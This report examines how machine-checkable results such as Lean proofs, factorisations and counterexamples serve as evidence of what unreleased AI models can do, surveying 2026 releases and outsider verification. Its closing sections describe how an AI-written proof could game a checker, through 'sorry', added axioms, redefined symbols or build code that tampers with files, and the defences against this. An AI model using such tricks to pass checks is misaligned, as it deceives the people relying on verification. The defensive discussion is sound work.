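# Machine-checkable results as public evidence of what unreleased AI models can do

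## What is a machine-checkable result, and how could it support a claim about a hidden model?

A machine-checkable result is a published output whose correctness a computer can test without trusting or running the system that produced it. Examples include the two factors of a large number and a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. In 2026 AI companies have used such results to announce what their unreleased models can do. On 6 October, for example, OpenAI released a broad set of results from what it called an "internal frontier model" (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The set included 722 papers, many with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

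Anyone with the right expertise can check the mathematics in such a release, but the claim about the model is much harder to check. A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which a program combines with an input to give an output. People have to run the model to learn what it can do, because they can't tell by reading the weights. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that no human can look at the matrices inside a chess-playing network and explain the insight that beats a grandmaster. But anyone who has the weights can run, copy and adapt the model, so a company that published them to prove its claim would be giving the model away.

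The usual evidence of a model's ability is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. When the model is hidden, the company runs the test and reports the score, and readers can only decide whether to believe it. The company may also let a few chosen outsiders question the model, but then everyone else has to trust those outsiders. A machine-checkable result seems to avoid this problem, because readers can check at least part of the evidence without trusting the company.

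### Hard to find, easy to check

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the number theorist Carl Pomerance (1996) recalled being asked to factor 8051 in five minutes, without a calculator, at a school mathematics contest in about 1960. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, then tried dividing by one number after another, but ran out of time. Dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) reaches a factor only at the twenty-third attempt. The trick was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

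Checking that answer takes one multiplication:

83 × 97 = (80 × 97) + (3 × 97) = 7760 + 291 = 8051

Multiplying the factors gives the same product whether the contestant saw the trick, tried the primes one by one or guessed. With factoring, as Pomerance put it, "the integers have the last and definitive word". This is why some outputs deserve trust even when they come from an untrustworthy source.

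The gap between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as numbers get larger. Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* once carried an estimate that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, while a computer can multiply two proposed factors of it in an instant. Mathematicians factored the number in 1994, using a method that Pomerance had invented after the estimate appeared. We know the check is easy, but the claim that a search is hard is usually a judgement about the methods people know at the time, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

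An easy, reliable check also makes an unreliable searcher useful, because earlier failures don't cast doubt on a result that passes. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) describes systems that pair language models, which often make mistakes in mathematics, with Lean, which rejects faulty proofs. The best system resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

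### A small theorem in Lean

Multiplication can confirm a pair of factors, but most theorems need an argument. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which each one is either an axiom of logic or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, one rule derives B from A and "A implies B". A machine can check each line. Mathematicians hardly ever wrote proofs that way because the lists are far too long, and Nesterov calls the idea that they did "a convenient lie". A proof assistant is software that makes this standard practical by turning a shorter, more readable argument into a fully detailed one and then checking it. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language.

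The contest problem makes a two-line theorem:

```
theorem composite_8051 : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, by rfl⟩
```

The text between the first colon and `:=` is the formal statement that there exist natural numbers *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The second line is the proof, which gives the numbers 83 and 97, followed by a short argument for each of the three conditions. Lean builds those arguments by calculation, using the commands `decide` and `rfl`.

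Lean expands the second line into a complete object, the proof term, and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, as "whole number" and "text" are types in programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the type that the author declared. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own kernels, describes this comparison as the step that decides whether a proof is accepted. If 97 were replaced with 91, the product would be 7553 and Lean would reject the theorem.

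A reader has to trust only the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, their notes from a lecture at MIT, call the commands, and any person or AI model that chose them, "untrusted search". They say the standard kernel is about 8,000 lines of code. Other programmers have written separate kernels, including one in a different programming language, so a sceptic can run the same proof through several.

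Unlike multiplication, a formal proof can establish a statement about infinitely many cases. One of the sample theorems on Lean's home page is Euclid's result that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. The proof takes an arbitrary *n*, multiplies together all the numbers from 1 to *n*, and adds 1. The total has a prime factor, which must be larger than *n*, because a prime of *n* or less would divide both the product and the total, and so would have to divide 1, which no prime does. No computer can try every *n*, but the kernel can establish the result for all of them by checking this argument once.

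Such a theorem also depends on a definition of "prime", and theorems in research mathematics depend on many definitions. Most projects take theirs from Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in it in March 2026, from 772 contributors. Its reviewers matter as much as its size. According to *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for anyone announcing a proof, Mathlib's maintainers have checked that its formal statements of several famous problems are faithful. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

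### What a laboratory can publish

The simplest machine-checkable artifact is a witness, an object that settles a question. For example, a nontrivial factor shows that a number is not prime, and a counterexample shows that a general claim is false. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states the Jacobian conjecture as the claim that a map built from polynomials in several complex variables is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is a non-zero constant. In 2026 an AI model found a map for which this fails. A sceptic can compute the determinant, confirm that it is a non-zero constant, and check that the map sends two different points to the same place, which no reversible map can do.

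The input that produces a hash is also a witness. A hash is a short code of fixed length that a standard program computes from any file. The same file always gives the same code, a changed file almost certainly gives a different one, and a good hash leaves no practical way to recover the file from the code. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that underlie a common form of digital signature. Each came with a seed, an arbitrary-looking number whose hash fixed part of the equation. Anyone could confirm that a seed gave its curve, but nobody could explain where the seeds came from. According to one rumour, a National Security Agency employee had hashed a joke sentence and forgotten the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. The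 cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the procedure and running it.

A formal proof, such as the Lean theorem about 8051, is the artifact that AI companies now publish most often for mathematics. Lean can also check a proof that a program meets its specification. Lean's home page has a short example, a routine that searches for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The accompanying theorem states that if the routine finds nothing, the number is not in the list. The proof covers every sorted list, including those that nobody would have thought to test.

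On a larger scale, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Freer and Subramanian report that this work exposed four bugs that testing had missed. But the proofs are about a 1,700-line model of Cedar written in Lean, while customers run a separate 15,700-line program. Amazon runs 100 million automatic comparisons of the two each night, which provide strong evidence, but not proof, that they behave the same way.

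A laboratory could also publish a cryptographic proof that a stated program gave a stated output. Checking the proof takes much less effort than running the program again. Some of these proofs are zero-knowledge, which means they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. Freer and Subramanian describe zkPi, a system that converts Lean theorems into zero-knowledge proofs. Of all these artifacts, only a cryptographic proof can be about the computation that produced an output, since factors, counterexamples and Lean proofs contain no information about where they came from.

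### Four steps from the artifact to the model

To get from a published file to a belief about a hidden model, a reader has to accept four things:

1. The artifact is valid. The factors multiply to the number, or the kernel accepts the proof.
2. It establishes the result claimed, and not some weaker or different result.
3. The named model produced it.
4. Producing it shows the ability claimed.

A computer can determine whether the artifact is valid at least as reliably as any other method. The kernels that check proofs are programs and can have bugs (Xena mentions one in Lean's), which is a good reason to run an important proof through more than one kernel.

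Software can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement someone wrote beforehand, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the announcement says in words, and so whether the artifact establishes the claimed result. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right and compiles: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be exposed because no proof of the statement could compile, but that check would miss a mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

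The formal theorem may also cover less than the paper claims. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 OpenAI results, the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, and added that OpenAI had never claimed it did. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single space with the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure is enough to disprove the conjecture. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). OpenAI also states in the papers that there are infinitely many such spaces, but Lean did not check that claim.

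The kernel cannot establish an artifact's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, because the file is the same whoever wrote it. Anthropic's headline on the elliptic curves credits Claude. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote that ten named people from Anthropic had solved the riddle. Both can be fair descriptions of people working with a model, and rerunning the recipe cannot show how they divided the work. Checking a proof in Lean also cannot show whether someone else had already written its arguments. The newsletter The AI Architect made this point about an earlier set of ten OpenAI proofs, in which Lean had verified each logical step.

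Even if a result's provenance is beyond doubt, readers still have to infer the ability of the model behind it. Acceptance by Lean's kernel doesn't measure difficulty. As the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarked in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 as readily as it certifies a deep theorem. The effort behind a result also matters, but outsiders can't recover OpenAI's figure for its October results, an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking", from the proofs.

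The strength of the evidence also depends on who chose the problem. Whoever set the contest question presumably started from 90² − 7², or from 83 and 97, and could have written down the factors of 8051 without any skill at factoring. A laboratory that picks its own number to factor could do the same. A solution to a famous open problem is better evidence, because nobody had the answer beforehand, but it does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve.

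## What have laboratories published about models they had not released?

In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that leading mathematicians had written to test AI. It published the model's attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), noting that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. When OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December, it attached a Lean proof that anyone could compile. The table lists the main mathematical releases from May onwards.

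| Date (2026) | Laboratory | Model, as described | Result | What came out | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | New general-purpose reasoning model | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Paper, companion paper by outsiders, abridged reasoning; no Lean code | Outside mathematicians |
| 1 August | OpenAI | Internal version of Astra, its "next major model" | Ten results on long-standing problems | Manuscripts, Lean code, narrations of the reasoning, a token cost of about $2,000 | Lean; OpenAI staff took responsibility |
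| 10 August | Anthropic | Unreleased research version of Claude | Lower bound on zeta zeros raised from 41.6% to 67.2% | Paper, note for experts, Lean code, transcripts, a count of 31 million output tokens | Lean; two Anthropic mathematicians; two outside experts |
| 4 September | Anthropic | Internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | First complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean, walk-through, excerpts of reasoning, a count of about 6 billion output tokens | Lean and two other checking tools; Kevin Buzzard |
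| 6 October | OpenAI | "Internal frontier model" | Hundreds of results | 722 manuscripts, Lean code for some, ten reasoning summaries, average computing time | Lean, where there was code |
| 20 November | Anthropic (one of its mathematicians) | Claude | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note; no paper | Volunteers with several proof checkers |
| 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Anthropic's was an internal research model of Claude | Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP | A paper and Lean code from each | Lean; no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's at release |
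| 4 December | OpenAI | Unnamed internal model | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Six papers and Lean code for one counterexample | Lean; specialists had begun to read the papers |

Laboratories describe these models in little detail, and an outsider can't look up an "internal frontier model". The August description was more useful than most because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which people can try on comparable problems. But the internal version may have differed from the released one.

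### From referees to Lean

The May result concerns a question that Erdős asked in 1946: among *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A rescaled grid gives slightly more, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give many more than that. According to OpenAI (2026), its model found arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs, for infinitely many values of *n* and some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a fixed δ this small contradicts the conjecture, which implies that the extra exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

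OpenAI relied on people to confirm that this proof was correct. A group of outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI also reported how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing time. Success rates like these are more direct evidence of a model's ability than a single proof, but readers could not check them.

Ten weeks later the company released ten results at once, in fields ranging from sphere packing to quantum complexity. One shows that some groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, cannot in a certain sense be captured by finite approximations. The release was 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, and conventional refereeing would have required specialists from every field involved. This time each result came with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten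 advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to the model and says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean code.

According to the same announcement, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for Sol, a model that OpenAI already sold. Companies bill for AI by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the $2,000 is a total, it comes to about $200 per result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took it to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, and added that there was no news of how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. Either way, the price is hypothetical because the internal model had no public rate, and it excludes the writing and the formalisation.

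Anthropic's August result concerns the zeta function. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros of this function that matter for the primes lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, mainly by combining earlier results in a new way.

Anthropic released an unusually full account of how this happened. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model with separate tasks. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's work, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman then studied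 the result, and outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper on short notice. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its only author and describes what each person did.

Anthropic also published transcripts. One of them, *How the one-half result was found*, follows a subagent through three and a half hours and 53 tool calls on the night of 3 August. The Claude that coordinated the work had told it to develop an idea for limiting the zeros off the line. The subagent found that this did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a different argument. The transcript reveals far more about the model than the finished proof does, including that it abandoned its instructions when they failed. But it lacks the model's thinking text, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the rest is complete.

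### Fermat in eleven days

The September release allowed a computer to check a whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the first time. It contained no new theorem of any importance, since Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the Xena blog, had been leading a community effort to formalise a proof since 2024. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), subtitled "Anthropic has beaten me to it", he noted that Fermat was the last theorem left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges.

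Claude translated a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument rather than the more modern proof that Buzzard had chosen. The run began on 7 August. According to Anthropic's record, dozens of agents proved 29,511 theorems over 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes earlier attempts in which agents made some initial progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, so that an agent can see what to prove next and reuse what others have finished.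 Peng's mathematical input was limited to occasional directions about which parts to do first.

So the formal proof is evidence about Claude working with a platform, since Claude had failed without it. It's also evidence of skill at filling gaps in human proofs. The agents had a route to follow, but human proofs leave out steps and rely on centuries of published work, most of which nobody had put into Lean, so the agents had to supply all of it. According to the summary of The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same task, thought the result taught us only what formalisation can now do, and nothing about mathematics.

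### The autumn releases

Mathematicians call OpenAI's October release "The Drop" (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Before the release, OpenAI took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish such results. About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, and OpenAI promised more as it obtained them. It also gave statistics on how many problems the model had attempted.

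The words "internal frontier model" in that announcement link to OpenAI's September post on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so the two releases probably came from the same model. They used very different amounts of resources, which a list of solved problems alone would not show. The October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives spoke of roughly 10,000 agents and "millions of dollars" for the Navier–Stokes work, which was a race against rival researchers.

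On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no paper. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, gave its length as more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have refereed a proof that long by reading it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code.

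A rival proof shows how unusual this was. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it when Williams wrote about it on 24 November.

The Riemann release is weaker evidence about a hidden model than the releases around it. Alpöge announced it himself, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) quotes a sentence from the note in which he wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude". The quoted sentence leaves open which Claude he used and how much of the mathematics was his.

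Three days later both laboratories proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, you pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply them together, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some of the products. Fast methods exist for the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications stays fast for the permanent as the table grows. The result is a simpler relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that answers that are easy to check are not always easy to find, and doesn't settle it.

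Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP was 70 pages long and came with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reported that an internal research model had found the result, written the paper and produced the formal proof, while researchers helped with the presentation. The project's page stated that no human mathematician had checked the proof, and Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) found that this was still true two days later. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's proof appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's and took a different route. It had about 440,000 lines of Lean, six times as many as Anthropic's proof of the same theorem, so the length of a formal proof is a poor guide to the theorem's difficulty.

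When OpenAI posted its six Poincaré papers in December, GeekRadar could already cite a public build in which Lean had accepted the central theorem with no gaps and only the standard axioms. Topologists were just starting to examine the papers, whose lead argument differs from the one in the code. In May, by contrast, experts had vouched for the proof, but there was no Lean code.

Every release in the table after May includes some Lean, though most of the papers in the October release came without code. In September Anthropic predicted that formal proofs would commonly accompany papers, and suggested that mathematicians might have no other feasible way to keep up with AI. Mathematicians might want formal proofs for papers like the one Alpöge announced on 23 August, which he wrote using Claude. It ran to nearly 100 pages and settled a well-known question about the six-dimensional sphere, but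 the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described it to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written" that readers could expect trouble with it.

### Results that need no proof assistant

Some of the year's results are much easier to check. In July Alpöge posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out that the function is short enough for one post. The function is three-dimensional, with a Jacobian determinant of −2, and it refutes the conjecture in every dimension above two. The original two-dimensional case remains open.

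Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge found the function using Fable. Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 on general release in June. Sceptics can give a public model the same problem and see how it does, so they needn't infer its ability from one success, but they have to allow for the chance that a newer version was trained on the answer.

An internal Claude model worked out where the elliptic-curve seeds came from, and Anthropic said it took less than half an hour. Anyone can repeat Valsorda's check, and the answer can't be a lucky guess, because a wrong procedure would produce different numbers.

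Factorisations are simpler still. RSA-260 and RSA-896 are large numbers that the security company RSA published as challenges, each the product of two primes. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896 had been factored. RSA chose the numbers, so nobody else could have started with two primes and multiplied them. But factoring numbers this large also depends on how many computers someone uses and for how long.

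An attack on a cipher is harder to reduce to one calculation. In July, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, then available only to selected organisations, to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. Willison put the spending on tokens at $100,000, fifty times OpenAI's figure for its ten theorems, which came a few days later.

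Anthropic has used Claude to produce formal proofs about programs rather than open problems in mathematics. In October, it announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. The properties are narrow. For example, one proof establishes that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Still, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken people 20 person-years, so the proofs for 123 libraries replace a lot of expert labour. They are also closer to work that customers might want than most of the theorems are.

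### The falling cost of formalisation

Automatic formalisation was still unreliable in May 2026. Meta claimed in a paper to have put 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, but Quanta Magazine reports that the result was full of errors. Four months later, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem satisfied the experts. By early November, the startup Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. Axiom said it had found 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable.

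The drop in time is clearest with Fermat, because Anthropic produced the proof twice. The first run took 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 9 November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced the proof in 30 hours with general tools.

The second run was about nine times faster, but it may not have used less computing. If all 1,000 agents ran throughout, they used 30,000 agent-hours. To use as many, the original team would have needed about 114 agents working around the clock for 11 days, and Anthropic described it only as "dozens". The gain could have come largely from running more agents at once. The second run clearly needed less human labour and special equipment, since it managed without Prove2Me.

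Formalisation can still take far more computation than discovery. The Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens, nearly 200 times the 31 million that Claude used to find the new zeta bound. Most of the difference comes from existing mathematics that the agents had to formalise first, and later projects can reuse some of that work.

Ordinary customers can already formalise smaller theorems. Anthropic reported that a few of its researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A Lean proof of a result that size no longer shows that a laboratory has an unreleased model that is unusually good at formalisation. If the model also discovered the result, the discovery might still show unusual skill.

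## How does an outsider check a published proof?

Eight days before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Xena set out four questions to ask about any body of Lean code, especially if an AI model wrote it. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks on Alpöge's code corresponded to these four questions. The people who ran the checks published logs, running times and scripts, so outsiders can follow the whole process.

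How much checking a proof needs depends on whether its author might cheat. The Lean language's official manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, has a section called *Validating a Lean Proof* that separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. As a precaution, it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious, whether or not the model has bad intentions. On the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) worried about "subtle hacks" in long proofs by AI models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting proofs accepted. Nobody wanted to read thousands of lines of such code, so Rute suggested reducing the job to a short file of statements and definitions that a person could check by hand.

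### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Only a person can judge whether a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Alpöge's code proves five theorems, and the main one uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib. The definition is the statement that every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even number. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this definition by removing each condition in turn. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta is zero at −2, where the real part is not ½.

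The condition that *s* is not 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary one, about −0.977. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it lacked this condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. If the arbitrary value had happened to be 0, the number 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false even if the real hypothesis were true. Since the value is not 0, the versions with and without the condition are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

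One of the other four theorems restates the Riemann hypothesis. The remaining three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences with a fixed gap, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge's release has its own definitions for these three, so Mathlib's reviewers had not already vetted those definitions. The certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities mentions only the Riemann hypothesis. A reader has about twenty lines to study in all, and relies on Mathlib for the definition of the zeta function.

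Other theorems need far more reading, because Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, according to Xena. The definitions that matter for Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. A wrong definition could easily have left a real group off the list and made the theorem false.

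### Does the code compile?

Compiling a large project takes a powerful machine. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He tried to compile them in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, but quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled.

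The Riemann code is larger, at 17 million lines in 175,187 files, or modules, but outsiders compiled it without borrowing machines from Anthropic. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland recorded in a public log at MIT, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that every module had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on 20 November, the day of the release. Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate build on the University of Waterloo's servers gave the same result.

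A Lean file can compile even when a proof has a gap, because authors can write `sorry` in place of any argument they haven't finished. If the whole proof that 8051 is composite were just `sorry`, Lean would give a warning but still compile the file. An author can also declare a new axiom and prove the theorem from it. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem relies on, including those used to prove other theorems it depends on. A `sorry` in any of these proofs appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

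A complete proof may use three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, such as 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one. All five of Alpöge's theorems depend on these three axioms and no others.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A project could contain a valid proof of something other than the statement people have read. For example, one of its files might replace a definition or change the meaning of a symbol, so that the final theorem looked right but was easier to prove. In a project of 17 million lines, nobody would find such a change by reading the files.

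Lean's developers wrote a tool called comparator to deal with this. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the person who wants to be convinced writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem without a proof. For the contest problem it would contain this line:

```
theorem composite_8051 : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 := sorry
```

The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator checks that the theorem statement and every definition it depends on are identical in both files, so a solution that redefined `*` would fail. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the proof through the kernel. The user must not compile the solution beforehand, since its code could secretly rewrite the challenge file.

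For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and the comparison mode of a new checker, con-leche, both confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library.

Comparator alone isn't enough to check a proof when the solver has to supply part of the statement. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver fill in an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. A solver could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Reservoir advises an extra check, possibly by a person, of any answer the solver supplies.

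### Is the proof valid?

Even if the statement is right, a proof might exploit a kernel bug or bypass the kernel altogether. A simple safeguard is to replay the compiled files, which sends every stored proof through the kernel again. This catches unchecked theorems that code added to the project during compilation.

A determined attacker can still defeat a replay, because Lean files are programs as well as proofs. The commands that build a proof can do anything on the computer that other programs can. The Lean Language Reference warns that if such code compromises the system, no later check on that system can be trusted. An attacker could also craft a compiled file that corrupts the replay tool's memory, because the tool doesn't validate the format of these files.

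For this reason, comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, a long list of definitions and proof terms. Checkers outside the sandbox read this list without running anything in it. Malicious code could still alter the file during the build, but the altered file would pass only if it still contained a valid proof of the right statement.

Different kernels can read the same export, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another that someone else wrote from scratch. The export of the Riemann proof was 61.6 GB. The table shows the state of Sutherland's checks at 22:05 UTC on release day. Threads are streams of work that a computer runs in parallel.

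| Check | Applied to | Result | Time or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay through Lean's kernel | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, a kernel in the language Rust | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | Full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads; about 50 GB of memory |
| con-leche, comparison mode | Challenge and export | Matched all five theorems | Under 4 min on 64 threads |
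| lean4lean, a separate kernel in Lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all; five needed a higher step limit | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Full export | Declined, because they did not support one data type in the proof | – |
| lean4lean, version supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | – | Could not read files from the older Lean that Alpöge used | – |
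| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Full export | Still running | One thread each |
| comparator, from start to finish | Challenge and solution | Statements and axioms passed in one run; kernels still running | Roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk |

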